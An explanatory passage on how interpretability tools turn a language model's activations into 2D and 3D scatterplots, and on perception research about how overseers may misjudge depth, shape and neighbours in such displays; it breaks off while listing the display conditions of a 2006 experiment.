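# Depth Cues and Projection Ambiguity in Displays of AI Models' Internal Representations

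## How a model's activations become a picture

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. In between, the model does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. People cannot read these lists directly, so interpretability tools often turn them into maps. These maps are scatterplots, flat or in simulated 3D, where each dot represents one list and nearby dots should have something in common. Some users of these maps are overseers, people who inspect an AI system to judge whether it is safe or behaves as intended.

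How well an overseer can read a map of a model's activations depends partly on the mathematics used to make it and partly on human vision, especially how people judge depth in pictures. Researchers have studied depth judgement extensively, but mostly with physical scenes or ordinary data. Few experiments have tested people on displays of a model's internals, so most predictions about overseers are inferred from other kinds of display.

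### Activations and features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation with two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper, and one with three would be a point in a room. Real activations are far longer, with 2,304 numbers in one of Google's small Gemma models and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Researchers still treat each one as a point, or as a vector, which is an arrow from the origin to that point.

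Most current language models are transformers, where the activations often come from the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it through attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

The single numbers in an activation seldom have a tidy meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron (one coordinate of an MLP's activation) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and gives each concept its own direction across many neurons. A feature is such a direction, or sometimes a small subspace, that researchers take to stand for one concept. On this view an activation is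 roughly a sum:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, an arrow of length one. Each f is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant offset.

Suppose activations have only three numbers, b is zero, and the model has four features: computer code at (1, 0, 0), Korean text at (0, 1, 0), questions at (0, 0, 1) and Shakespeare at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Someone asks about *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and the activation is (3, 4, 2). That equals 5 times Shakespeare plus 2 times question, but it also equals 3 times code plus 4 times Korean plus 2 times question. With more features than coordinates, the activation alone doesn't determine which features are present, so we also have to assume that only a few are active at once.

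A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations on that assumption. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction from a large learned dictionary and adds up the results. In the common version, training penalises both the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one and the sum of the strengths. Both readings of (3, 4, 2) rebuild it perfectly, but training favours the reading with Shakespeare because its strengths add up to 7 rather than 9.

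Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs in this way on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of strengths for each input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that an SAE can be sparse and rebuild activations well without having recovered the structure that the model uses.

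### From the layer to the viewer

Someone who wants to draw activations first has to choose a layer. A passage of 100 tokens passing through 26 layers produces 2,600 activations in the residual stream alone, and a map of one layer leaves out the other 25. The place within the layer matters too. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the residual stream holds accumulated information, while the outputs of attention or of an MLP show what one component contributed. A dot for a residual-stream activation therefore doesn't show what each component contributed.

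The next choice is what each dot represents. In Yang, Tompkin and colleagues (2022), *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*, each dot is one input, placed according to its activation in a network's last hidden layer. In Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, each dot is one of 16,384 features that an SAE learned from a Gemma model. The two kinds of map can look similar but show different things. A map of inputs shows which inputs the model represents in similar ways, but not which features are responsible. A map of features stays the same whatever the model is processing, so it can show that a feature is currently active only if the tool lights up its dot. It also has no dot for anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The number of dots depends partly on a choice made by whoever trained the SAE. Bricken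 and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons.

The next choice is the metric, the rule that assigns distances and angles to points or vectors. For example, the Shakespeare question is at (3, 4, 2), a plain statement about Shakespeare is at (3, 4, 0), and a third activation, at (6, 8, 4), has the question's features at double strength. The statement is closer to the question by straight-line distance (2 units against about 5.4), but the doubled activation is closer by angle (0 degrees against about 22). A map built on one metric omits what the other would have shown. Whether activations have any natural metric is disputed, because engineers can alter a model's weights so that its internal coordinates change while every output stays the same (a function-preserving reparameterisation).

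The next step is dimension reduction, which computes two or three coordinates for each point from its original many. Three methods produce most of the maps that an overseer is likely to see.

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two or three perpendicular directions along which the points spread out most and drops the rest, producing a kind of shadow of the cloud. The share of the total variance that the kept directions hold shows how much is missing, and it varies a great deal between datasets. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into 768 numbers. The first two directions held 6.6% of the variance. For preprocessed measurements of 23,800 mouse brain cells, the first two directions held 49.1%.

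The t-SNE method arranges the dots so that each point's close neighbours in the original space stay near it and other points lie apart, without trying to preserve large distances. The user sets a number called perplexity, which is loosely a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. The axes of the map have no meaning of their own, and Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) warn in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* that the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them may not mean anything either.

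UMAP belongs to the same family as t-SNE. De Bodt and colleagues compare both methods to a physical system in which neighbouring dots attract one another while all dots repel one another. The attraction is stronger in UMAP, so its clusters are tighter and more sharply separated. Yang and colleagues tried PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on their networks and chose t-SNE, because PCA left the clusters indistinguishable and UMAP packed dots of the same class so tightly that they looked cluttered.

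All of these methods produce false neighbours, pairs that lie close on the map but far apart in the original space. t-SNE and UMAP also produce missing neighbours, pairs that are close in the original space but apart on the map. PCA does not produce missing neighbours, because dropping directions can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it. A third coordinate gives the method more freedom in placing points, and Yang and colleagues note that a 3D reduction is often more faithful to the data than a 2D one. This is the main argument for simulated 3D, but the next step introduces a drawback.

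Rendering takes points that already have three coordinates and draws them on a flat screen as seen from one viewpoint. All the points along one ray from the viewer land on the same spot in the image, which is the line-of-sight ambiguity. From a viewpoint straight above them, the question at (3, 4, 2) and the statement at (3, 4, 0) coincide. Turning the cloud separates them, because the computer still has the third coordinate. If dimension reduction had removed that coordinate, the two dots would coincide from every viewpoint.

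Research on depth perception bears directly only on rendering and on how viewers interpret the rendered image. It can predict how well a person will recover a dot's three coordinates from the screen, but mathematics is needed to judge whether those three fairly summarize the original 2,304 coordinates. Flat maps and scatterplot matrices, which are grids of flat scatterplots with one for each pair of dimensions, have no depth to misjudge, though dots can still cover one another.

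Yang and colleagues describe the process as a series of approximations in which the hidden layer approximates the model's internal representation, the reduced points approximate the hidden layer, and, in the last step, a fallible person reads the plot. Errors can carry over from each stage to the next, so a viewer's wrong answer is not enough to identify the stage where the error began.

### Depth cues

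A depth cue is information in an image, or in the way the image changes over time, from which a viewer infers distance. The eyes themselves supply a few more. These are the ones that matter for displays of points:

- Occlusion: a nearer dot hides part or all of a farther one.
- Relative size: among dots of equal true size, the farther one makes a smaller image.
- Linear perspective: parallel lines, such as the edges of a box around the data, converge with distance.
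- Texture gradient: evenly spaced marks look finer and denser farther away.
- Shading and shadow: the fall of light on a ball or surface indicates its form and its position among its neighbours.
- Haze: distant things have less contrast, an effect that software imitates by fading far dots into the background.
- Blur: things in front of or behind the point of focus look less sharp.
- Stereo, or binocular disparity: each eye receives a slightly different image, which requires a headset or another special display.
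- Vergence and accommodation: the eyes turn inward and the lenses change shape for near objects, but at an ordinary monitor both fit the distance of the screen, whatever the picture shows.
- Motion: when the viewer moves or the cloud turns, near and far dots shift by different amounts. Seeing three-dimensional form from such shifts is structure from motion.

Au, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting ordinal and metric depth information interferes with depth matching*, distinguish occlusion, which shows only that one thing is nearer than another, from disparity, which can also show how much nearer if the viewing distance is known. Occlusion can distort the depth people judge from disparity. Twelve observers in an augmented-reality headset judged the distance of a virtual letter near a real surface 1.2 metres away. They were accurate when the letter was in front of the surface, but judged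 it too near when its disparity placed it behind the surface while it stayed visible on top.

Overlap can suggest depth even where the data have none. Yang and colleagues considered placing their flat maps in a 3D scene with every dot at depth zero, but decided against it partly because the order in which the computer drew the dots suggested a third dimension.

### Four oversight tasks

"Reading a map" covers several jobs, and a display that serves one of them may be useless for another.

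The simplest task is checking whether a known feature is active. The overseer wants to know how strongly a feature, perhaps one that responds to deceptive text, activates on a given input. Bricken and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the uses of a good decomposition. The strength is a single number, so a bar or a printed figure can show it without a map. However, a strength of zero does not prove that the information is absent. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, an SAE may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may absorb a broader one. For example, a Shakespeare feature might also carry "English literature", leaving the general literature feature inactive.

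The case for pictures is much stronger when the task is to find unexpected groups or outliers, since the overseer does not know beforehand what to look for. De Bodt and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated", and they report discoveries of their own, including clusters of retracted papers in a map of abstracts. Maps have also revealed duplicated samples and wrong labels. The same review treats such a discovery as a hypothesis that someone must then test by other means. An overseer who sees an unexpected, isolated group of dots therefore has a reason to inspect the inputs behind it.

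In the third task, the overseer tries to understand the shape of one representation, which may be a line, a ring, a sheet or something more tangled. Some concepts may not lie along a single direction, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe SAE variants that model subspaces and curved surfaces. Of the four tasks, this one probably depends most on depth perception, because a ring seen edge-on looks like a line unless the overseer has another viewpoint or a good depth cue.

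The remaining task is comparing two models, or two stages in the training of one. Yang and colleagues saved a network after every epoch (one pass through the training data), fed each saved version the same test inputs, and plotted the last hidden layer. The plots changed systematically as the network's accuracy changed. But t-SNE can lay out the same data differently on successive runs, so a difference between two maps may not reflect a difference between the models. Yang and colleagues kept the settings and the random seed fixed. To compare two dictionaries, of 512 and 4,096 features, Bricken and colleagues placed both sets in a single UMAP map, where any distortion at least applies to the two together.

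## What a flat image can tell a viewer about depth

Suppose dot A is at (1, 1, 0) and dot B is at (1, 1, 5), where x runs across the screen, y runs up it and z runs away from the viewer. In a view straight along z, both dots fall at (1, 1) on the screen, and A hides B if the dots are opaque. Nothing on the screen shows that B is 5 units behind A. Because of this line-of-sight ambiguity, a still picture of 1,000 plain dots fits almost any combination of 1,000 depths.

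Turning the cloud about its vertical axis by an angle θ moves each dot sideways to

x′ = x cos θ − z sin θ

and leaves its height alone. After a turn of 10 degrees, A is at 0.98 and B is at 0.12. The gap between them is 5 sin 10°, or about 0.87. In general, two dots on one line of sight separate by their difference in depth times the sine of the turn, so a viewer who knows the turn can work out the depth from the gap. A viewer who doesn't know it has to recover the turn from the picture as well.

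The formula assumes orthographic projection, in which the renderer drops z, so distant objects aren't drawn smaller. Much of the theory of depth perception makes the same assumption, which is reasonable when an object is small compared with its distance from the viewer.

### Depth from motion

People do see depth in moving pictures of this kind. Todd (1998), in *Theoretical and Biological Limitations on the Visual Perception of 3D Structure*, describes the classic demonstration, which the psychologists Wallach and O'Connell published in 1953. They put wire figures on a turntable between a lamp and a translucent screen, so that observers saw only the shadows. The shadows looked like flat patterns until the turntable moved, when they could suddenly look like solid objects rotating in depth. Todd and Bressan (1990), in *The perception of 3-dimensional affine structure from minimal apparent motion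 sequences*, also write that observers describe a stationary display of random dots as flat noise but see its structure immediately when it starts to rotate.

To get depth from two views, a viewer first has to match each dot in one view with the same dot in the other, then judge whether the dots could belong to one rigid object. Shimon Ullman, who worked out much of this theory in the late 1970s, proved a useful test for rigidity. If the object is rigid, one picture can always be turned in its own plane so that all the dots move along parallel lines. Non-rigid motion would very rarely pass this test by coincidence.

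The distance each dot moves along those lines then indicates its depth. For a small turn, the formula above is close to x′ = x − zθ, with θ in radians, so a dot moves by its depth from the axis times the turn. Two views give only this product, so the gap of 0.87 between A and B fits a depth difference of 5 and a turn of 10 degrees as well as it fits a difference of 10 and a turn of 5 degrees. Because the same turn applies to every dot, a viewer who guesses 5 degrees when the true turn is 10 will see the whole cloud at about twice its true depth. With larger turns, the wrong guess also skews the cloud a little. Two views therefore reduce the 1,000 unknown depths to one unknown, the amount of stretch along the line of sight.

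If the object is rigid, a third view can show how far it is stretched in depth. With a dot C added at (2, 1, 0) and the cloud turned another 10 degrees, the gap between A and C is now 0.94. A viewer who had settled on the doubled depths could pick a second turn that explains the new gap between A and B, but would then expect A and C to be 0.96 apart. Ullman's theorem shows that three distinct views of four points that don't all lie in one plane are enough even when the viewer also doesn't know the axis of rotation. However, a cloud turning left and its mirror image in depth turning right still produce the same film, because reversing the sign of every z and of θ leaves the formula unchanged.

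Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn divided the problem into two stages, and later researchers adopted the division. As Werkhoven and van Veen (1995) summarise it in *Extraction of relief from visual motion*, two views of four points give an object's affine structure, and a third view gives its metric structure if we assume the object is rigid. Affine properties stay the same under any uniform stretch or skew. They include whether points lie in one plane, whether two lines are parallel, and the ratio of two lengths in the same direction. Metric properties are angles and the relative lengths of lines in different directions, and a stretch in depth changes them.

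The small difference between 0.94 and 0.96 suggests why a third view might not help a person much. The extra information lies in slight changes in the dots' speed, which human vision detects poorly. Todd reports that the Weber fraction, the smallest noticeable change as a share of the original quantity, is typically 0.2 to 0.3 for acceleration but below 0.05 for speed or displacement.

### The bas-relief ambiguity

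Shading offers another route to depth, with a similar limit. A bas-relief is a sculpture with flattened depth that can look fully rounded from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, explain the effect mathematically. Let z be the depth of a surface at each point (x, y) of its image. The generalised bas-relief transformation replaces that depth with

z′ = λz + μx + νy

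Here λ stretches or flattens the surface, while μ and ν tilt it sideways and up or down. Every image of the original surface under one light is identical, including its shadows, to an image of the transformed surface under a light with a different direction and strength. Changing the light therefore cannot reveal λ, μ or ν from a fixed viewpoint.

The proof assumes an orthographic projection and a matte surface. It allows any number of lights, but each must be so far away that its rays are parallel. The transformed surface also needs a different pattern of light and dark paint to compensate for its altered slopes. Only the result about shadows holds for every material. Belhumeur and colleagues note that a viewer's prior information about the paint and the strength of the lights can fix the shape up to a mirror reversal in depth.

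The transformation keeps flat surfaces flat and parallel lines parallel. If λ is positive, two points on the same line of sight keep their depth order, but points in different parts of the image can swap. For example, the point (0, 0, 0) is nearer to the viewer than (2, 0, 1). With λ = 1, μ = −1 and ν = 0, the second point's depth becomes −1, so it is now nearer than the first.

A small movement of the object or the viewer removes the uncertainty about tilt but leaves λ open, for the reason given earlier: the image shows depth times turn. Belhumeur and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a scanned human head. They turned the flattened head by 7 degrees, the true one by 5 and the elongated one by 3.5, and the three images came out nearly identical. Perspective helps in theory, because two perspective views can determine an object's shape. When the movement is small, though, slight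 errors in measuring the images produce large errors in the estimated relief. (There is a loose parallel with the changes of coordinates inside a model that leave its outputs alone, except that here the thing that stays the same is an image.)

### What people judge well and badly

The theory predicts that people who rely on pairs of views will be good at affine judgements and bad at metric ones. Todd and Bressan tested this in four experiments with computer-drawn line figures that rocked back and forth in depth. Each sequence had from 2 to 8 distinct frames, 3 degrees apart, and observers could watch for as long as they liked. Each experiment had only four or five observers, including Todd, Bressan or both. The thresholds below are the differences at which observers were right about three-quarters of the time.

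| Judgement | Threshold | Are two views enough in theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a line change length as it rotates? | 2% per frame | Yes |
| Do two facets lie in one plane? | 2.6 degrees | Yes |
| Which of two lines in different directions is longer? | 25% | No |
| Is an angle smaller or larger than a right angle? | 36 degrees between the two alternatives | No |

Todd and Bressan designed the length task so that the line that was longer in 3D was shorter on the screen in half of the trials. When one line was 1.3 times as long as the other, which is a large difference, observers chose correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

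The errors look like those of someone who doesn't know the turn. Suppose one end of a line is fixed. If the line has length L on the screen, and its free end moves a distance D there during a small turn of ε, then its length in 3D is

√(L² + (D/ε)²)

Todd and Bressan calculated that an otherwise perfect observer who picked the value of 1/ε at random on each trial would score 60% when the length ratio was 1.1 and 82% when it was 1.3. The human observers scored 62.3% and 79.1%.

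Extra frames made no significant difference to judgements of length or rigidity, but they improved performance by 5% for angles and 9% for flatness. This conflicts with earlier work by Ellen Hildreth and colleagues, who found that more frames improved judgements of 3D structure. Todd and Bressan attribute the conflict to Hildreth's sequences playing only once, so that the longer ones also gave people more time to look.

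In *The perceptual analysis of structure from motion for rotating objects*, Norman and Todd generated wire figures with 12 randomly placed corners and rotated them through a full circle in 100 steps. As each figure turned, the computer repeatedly stretched and squeezed it, either along the line of sight or sideways. At the strongest setting, a corner's distance from the axis differed from its average by as much as 78%. Five observers rated how rigid each figure looked.

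Figures that stretched sideways looked less rigid as the stretching increased, until observers could barely make out the rotation. Figures that stretched along the line of sight looked perfectly rigid at every setting, and observers noticed only that the rotation seemed to speed up and slow down. No rigid object could have produced those images, and a published algorithm that compares three views at a time detected the stretching even when it was far weaker. Norman and Todd report that informal checks with random dots gave the same result.

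This is strong evidence that people can barely detect stretching in depth, but it shows that the two-view account is incomplete, because an observer who used only pairs of views would have seen the sideways stretching as rigid too. Norman and Todd suggest that people may notice whether points are speeding up or slowing down without being able to use the exact acceleration.

More depth cues don't seem to fix the problem of judging lengths. In *The Visual Perception of Three-Dimensional Length* (Norman, Todd and colleagues, 1996), three of its authors compared lines shown one after the other and heard a beep after each correct answer. When the lines were parallel and flat on the screen, they needed a difference of 2.5 to 4.2% to tell the lengths apart. When the lines were at various angles in 3D, shown with both stereo and motion, they needed 11 to 15%. This rose to 19 to 26% when the simulated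 viewing distance also varied. Three expert observers are a small sample, but their expertise and the feedback should have made them better at this than a typical viewer.

The same researchers then tried real objects. Six people, free to move their heads, sat at a table with small red lights on it and adjusted a line on a monitor to match the gap between two of the lights. Each person's repeated settings varied by only 5 to 10% but were systematically wrong, so poor graphics alone do not explain the errors.

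People do better on the general form of a surface. In *The visual perception of 3D shape*, Todd reviews an experiment in which observers judged the profiles of randomly shaped, textured objects. Their judgements of where the surface bulged and dipped correlated almost perfectly with the real shape, but every observer underestimated the depth of the relief, by 38 to 75%. In another study, Koenderink and colleagues asked observers to judge the shapes of Constantin Brancusi's sculptures from photographs, using several methods. The shapes one person reported with two methods sometimes had a correlation close to zero. Almost all of this disagreement disappeared once the researchers allowed for a skew in depth, which the bas-relief transformation leaves undetermined.

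Todd's 1998 review concludes that people accurately judge how the parts of an object connect, the order of things in depth, and affine properties in general, but that they judge 3D lengths and angles by improvised rules of thumb. The claim about affine properties may be slightly too strong. Werkhoven and van Veen showed three observers a rotating triangle of dots that defined a plane, with two further dots at different distances from it, and asked which of the two was farther from the plane. The ratio of the two distances is an affine property, so the speeds of the dots are enough to determine it. When the plane faced the viewer, observers could detect a difference of about 11%. When it slanted by 45 degrees, they needed 25% and became biased, so that the lower dot had to be 27% farther from the plane before the distances looked equal. Werkhoven and van Veen could explain most of this by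 errors in judging the speed of each dot.

These experiments did not use displays of a model's activations, but the results suggest that an overseer viewing a rotating cloud should be able to recognise a flat, closed ring. The ring still looks flat and closed however much the viewer misjudges its depth. The overseer could easily mistake a circle for a long ellipse, or the reverse, because telling them apart requires a metric judgement.

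Judging which dots are neighbours is also risky. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the dot at (3, 0, 0) or the one at (1, 0, 2) is more similar to the dot at (0, 0, 0). The second is closer, at a distance of about 2.2. But to a viewer who sees twice the true depth, it appears to be 4.1 away, so the first looks closer. The viewer is unlikely to notice the mistake, because the renderer has drawn all three dots correctly and the cloud looks rigid throughout.

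### What a cloud of dots leaves out

Several of the best depth cues depend on surfaces. One is shading, and the formal theory of shape from shading assumes, among other things, smooth surfaces on opaque objects of uniform material (Koenderink, 2012). A cloud of separate dots has no such surface. Software can draw each dot as a small shaded ball, but the shading then shows that the ball is round, not how far away it is.

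A texture gradient indicates distance only if the real spacing of the marks is even. In a scatterplot, the viewer is trying to learn the spacing, so a patch of crowded dots could be either a distant region or a tight cluster.

A cloud of dots also lacks contours. An object's outline is so informative that, according to Todd's later review, people can often recognise the object from its silhouette. A cloud has only a ragged edge, which depends on the positions of a few outlying dots. Lines between dots could supply some contours, but a line implies a connection that the data may not support.

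That leaves motion as the main cue to a cloud's form on an ordinary monitor, but motion works less well with scattered dots than with solid objects. Todd describes an experiment with sequences of just two alternating frames, in which connected lines and dense dots on smooth, opaque surfaces gave the most coherent impressions of a solid object. Random dots scattered through a volume gave significantly less coherent impressions.

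The speed of rotation may also change how deep a cloud of dots looks. If people judge depth from how far the dots move, the same cloud should look deeper when it turns faster. Todd cites an experiment by Jeffrey Liter and colleagues that found this for random dots in a volume. In a similar experiment by Todd and Norman with corrugated surfaces, perceived depth stayed about the same over large changes in speed. Results from solid objects may therefore not apply to rotating scatterplots. Two viewers who spin the same cloud at different speeds might disagree about its shape.

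Werkhoven and van Veen drew their five dots in six ways: alone, with various connecting lines, and with the triangle filled in. Lines from the two test dots to the triangle made the dots look more like parts of one object and reduced the bias in observers' answers. They didn't help observers detect smaller differences, presumably because they added no depth information that the moving dots lacked.

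### Occlusion, clutter and conflicting cues

In principle, one cue can resolve an ambiguity that another leaves. Occlusion can rule out the mirror reversal that orthographic motion permits, and stereo could determine the unknown stretch if the viewer knows the distance to the object. But Norman and colleagues found that observers compared 3D lengths about equally well with stereo alone, motion alone and both together. Perspective may not help much either. Todd cites experiments in which the depth of a rotating cylinder looked too large or too small even when the perspective was strong.

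Cues can also conflict. A monitor's constant focus, for example, indicates that the picture is flat. Norman and colleagues considered whether this could explain their observers' errors. Focus matters most at short distances, so the conflict should make near lines look the most compressed, but nearer lines looked longer than distant lines of the same length. Todd and Bressan's observers also tended to see too much depth in moving figures on a flat screen. The missing focus cue may still have some effect, but it can't be the main cause of these errors. Au and colleagues' experiment with a virtual letter suggests that occlusion is harder to override.

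A dense cloud has a lot of occlusion, which shows depth order but also hides data. *Evaluation of depth perception in crowded volumes* (Lesar, Bohak and Marolt, 2024) measured how well people judge depth in such conditions. In an online test, 47 participants watched five-second videos in which the camera circled slightly around a 3D scene. Three of the scenes were crowded, showing mitochondria from a mouse bladder cell, glass fibres in a polymer, or simulated pebbles. A scan of a human torso was included for comparison. When a video stopped, three markers appeared, and the participant used a slider from 0 to 1 to place one of them in depth between the other two.

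Over 4,340 estimates, the average error was 0.154 for the mitochondria, 0.164 for the fibres, 0.198 for the torso and 0.210 for the pebbles. Random answers would be wrong by a third of the scale on average. The rendering method mattered much less than the object shown. Errors were between 0.175 and 0.186 for all four methods, which ranged from simple surface drawing to a full simulation of scattered light, and the differences were not statistically significant.

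Lesar and colleagues attribute this to the moving camera, since earlier studies with still images found that the rendering method does matter. That is plausible, but every video in their test included motion, so they couldn't compare it with a still version. Crowding also can't fully explain the differences between scenes, because the uncrowded torso produced almost as much error as the pebbles. The torso was partly transparent, and participants may have been unsure which structure a marker referred to.

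Of the four scenes, the pebbles are the most like a scatterplot. Lesar and colleagues point out that small objects are usually either completely visible or completely hidden, whereas a large object is often partly covered, and the point where its edge disappears behind another object shows which is in front. The pebbles were also hard to follow as the camera moved. Both problems should apply to small dots in a 3D map. Larger dots would show depth order more clearly where they overlap, but they would also hide more of the data.

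Clutter can also distort judgements of density. Scaccia (2019), in *A Perceptual Study of Occlusion and Luminance in 3-D Clutter*, filled a volume with many small surfaces and asked observers whether the front half or the back half was denser. Observers were biased towards the back half when the surfaces hid little of one another, and towards the front half when they hid a lot. An overseer comparing a near cluster with a far one could therefore overestimate the density of either, depending on how crowded the display is.

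Scaccia also varied the brightness of surfaces with their depth. Observers could use the pattern of occlusion to work out whether darker surfaces were nearer or farther. But when the two surfaces they had to compare differed in colour from the rest of the clutter, they tended to assume that the darker one was farther away. Software that fades distant dots into a black background makes them darker, which fits this assumption. On a white background, the same fading makes distant dots brighter, so an overseer looking at a few highlighted dots may tend to read their depth order backwards.

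## Experiments with flat and 3D displays of physical scenes

An air-defence officer needs to know where each aircraft is in three-dimensional space, and a radiologist needs to know how far a tumour lies from a blood vessel. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long tested whether 3D or flat views work better for such people. A 3D view here is a picture of the scene from an oblique angle, usually on an ordinary screen. A flat view shows the scene from straight along one axis, as a map shows land from above.

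### Shape and relative position

By the late 1990s, many comparisons of flat and 3D displays had produced contradictory results. In 1999 a group working for the US Navy tested the idea that the better view depends on the task, and in 2001 it published a fuller set of experiments in the journal *Human Factors*. According to the summary in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control* (Smallman, St. John and Cowen, 2002), 3D views help people understand an object's shape, while flat views help them judge where objects are relative to one another.

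*Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain* (St. John, Oonk and Cowen, 2000) describes how the group began with small blocks built from cubes. In a shape task, participants saw either one 3D view of a block or a set of flat views, then picked out the same block from three real ones on a table. They were faster and more accurate with the 3D view, even when they had to allow for a 90-degree rotation.

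In the position tasks, a ball hung above the block. Participants had to find the cube directly beneath the ball, then count the moves from a red cube to the ball, for example 3 up, 2 east and 1 north. Because the ball's position is ambiguous in a single 3D view, participants had either two 3D views or three flat ones, from the top, front and side. With the flat views, they found the cube much faster and counted the moves faster and more accurately.

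Blocks are a special case because a viewer who knows that every corner is a right angle and every edge has the same length can correct for some of the distortion in a 3D view. St. John and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with 13 real landscapes, each 7 by 9 miles. Participants saw a shaded view from 45 degrees, a shaded view from directly above, or a topographic map with contour lines coloured by height.

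| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine standing at the centre and facing one corner, then choose the correct ground-level view from four | 18 | Faster with either shaded view than with the contour map; no significant difference in accuracy |
| Decide whether someone at A could see B | 27 | Faster with the 45-degree view than with the contour map; no significant difference in accuracy |
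| Decide whether A or B is higher | 27 | More accurate with the contour map than with either shaded view; no significant difference in speed |

The results fit the proposed division, though St. John and colleagues concede that they were less dramatic than those for blocks. There is also some doubt about the cause. In the ground-level task, the shaded view from straight above worked as well as the oblique one, so the advantage may have come largely from the shading. In the height task, people using the contour map only had to compare two colours, and an oblique view with the same coloured lines might have done just as well. The height result is therefore better evidence for showing a needed quantity explicitly than for using flat views. The block experiments are stronger evidence for flat views because they had no colour code for height.

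The navy group explains the advantage of flat views by the line-of-sight ambiguity. Suppose a camera looks down on a scene at an angle e to the ground. If we ignore perspective, a ball at distance d into the scene and height h appears on the screen at

v = d sin e + h cos e

From straight above, e is 90 degrees and v equals the ground distance d, so the view shows distance exactly but not height. At 45 degrees, v is about 0.71 × (d + h), so a ball 3 units into the scene and 1 unit up appears at the same spot as a ball 1 unit in and 3 units up. The oblique view gives some information about both distance and height but determines neither. A flat view leaves only one dimension ambiguous, and another view can supply it.

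Perspective adds its own distortions. Smallman and colleagues asked people to match the lengths of 10 posts in a 3D scene to a reference post, from four viewing angles between 90 and 22.5 degrees. People undercorrected for the shortening of distances running into the scene and overcorrected for the shortening of heights. They matched lengths correctly in both directions along the ground only when viewing the scene from straight above.

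Such errors affect judgements of shape less. A hillside is a continuous surface with shading, and a ridge still looks like a ridge even if the viewer misjudges its depth. St. John and colleagues expect the most trouble with small objects separated by empty space, such as aircraft on a controller's screen. They think extra depth cues will not overcome the foreshortening in these cases.

### What stereo adds

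The navy experiments used ordinary monitors, so they could not show whether stereo would have rescued the 3D views. In 2014 John McIntire and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a large review of experiments on stereo displays. Gruchalla, Raghupathi and Brunhart-Lupo (2021), in *Structure Perception in 3D Point Clouds*, report that it covered 184 experiments from 162 publications. Stereo had a clear benefit in 60% of them, and the rest favoured the alternative or gave mixed or inconclusive results. The share with a clear benefit varied by task:

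- finding, identifying or classifying objects: 65%
- judging positions or distances: 57%
- spatial understanding: 52%
- navigation: 42%

According to a summary by the trade writer Arthur Berman, the review compared stereo with non-stereo displays, so its figure for positions and distances does not necessarily contradict the navy group's findings. The non-stereo display could have been the same 3D picture without stereo. Adding stereo might improve a 3D view and still leave it worse than a set of flat views.

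*What is 3D good for?*, an earlier review by the same team (McIntire, Havig and Geiselman, 2012), suggests why stereo did well in the count on tasks that involve finding objects. Stereo can break camouflage and make an object seem to pop out from its surroundings. Stereo can also help with only one part of a task. In *Judgments of azimuth and elevation*, a stereo display improved estimates of how high one object was relative to another, but not of its compass direction.

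A count of this kind shows that a benefit is common across many laboratories and tasks, but not how large it is. If stereo always helped slightly, and each experiment had a 60% chance of detecting the effect, about 60% of experiments would report a benefit. About 60% would also report one if stereo helped enormously in 60% of situations and did nothing in the others. A count also gives an experiment with 8 people the same weight as one with 80, and it is biased if journals tend to publish clear results. The experiments in the review span 51 years, so many of them used outdated hardware. Without knowing how many experiments each percentage is based on, we can't tell whether the gap between 42% and 57% reflects anything about the tasks.

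Average results do not apply to every viewer. In *Clinically Normal Stereopsis Does Not Ensure a Performance Benefit*, Watamaniuk, McIntire and colleagues (2014) found that some people who pass clinical tests of stereo vision still have difficulty with depth tasks on stereo displays. One participant performed worse whenever the display included any stereo cues.

### Flat and 3D views together

Many jobs involve both shape and position. In a task described by Smallman and colleagues, participants had to place a chain of radio antennas across a landscape, out of sight of enemy units. They did better with a flat map than with a 3D view, apparently because they spent most of their time on exact placement. When they only had to pick the most promising of three routes, they were much faster with the 3D view. The navy group therefore recommended using a 3D view to learn the layout, then switching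 to flat views for precise work, an approach it called "Orient and Operate." Participants did best at the antenna task with both views side by side, but the gain was small. Smallman and colleagues suspect people lost time finding their place again each time they switched views.

The most detailed test of such combinations is by Tory, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2006), in *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays*. They gave 40 students a version of the ball-and-block task, in which the students estimated the empty space beneath the ball, from 0 to 2 cubes in half-cube steps. Eight students used each of five displays:

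- flat views alone, drawn at a slant like the faces of a box
- two 3D views from different angles, as in the navy experiment
- one 3D view with a light directly overhead, so that the ball cast a shadow on the block
- an "orientation icon" display, with flat views beside a 3D view
- an "ExoVis" display, with flat views arranged around the 3D view in the same scene

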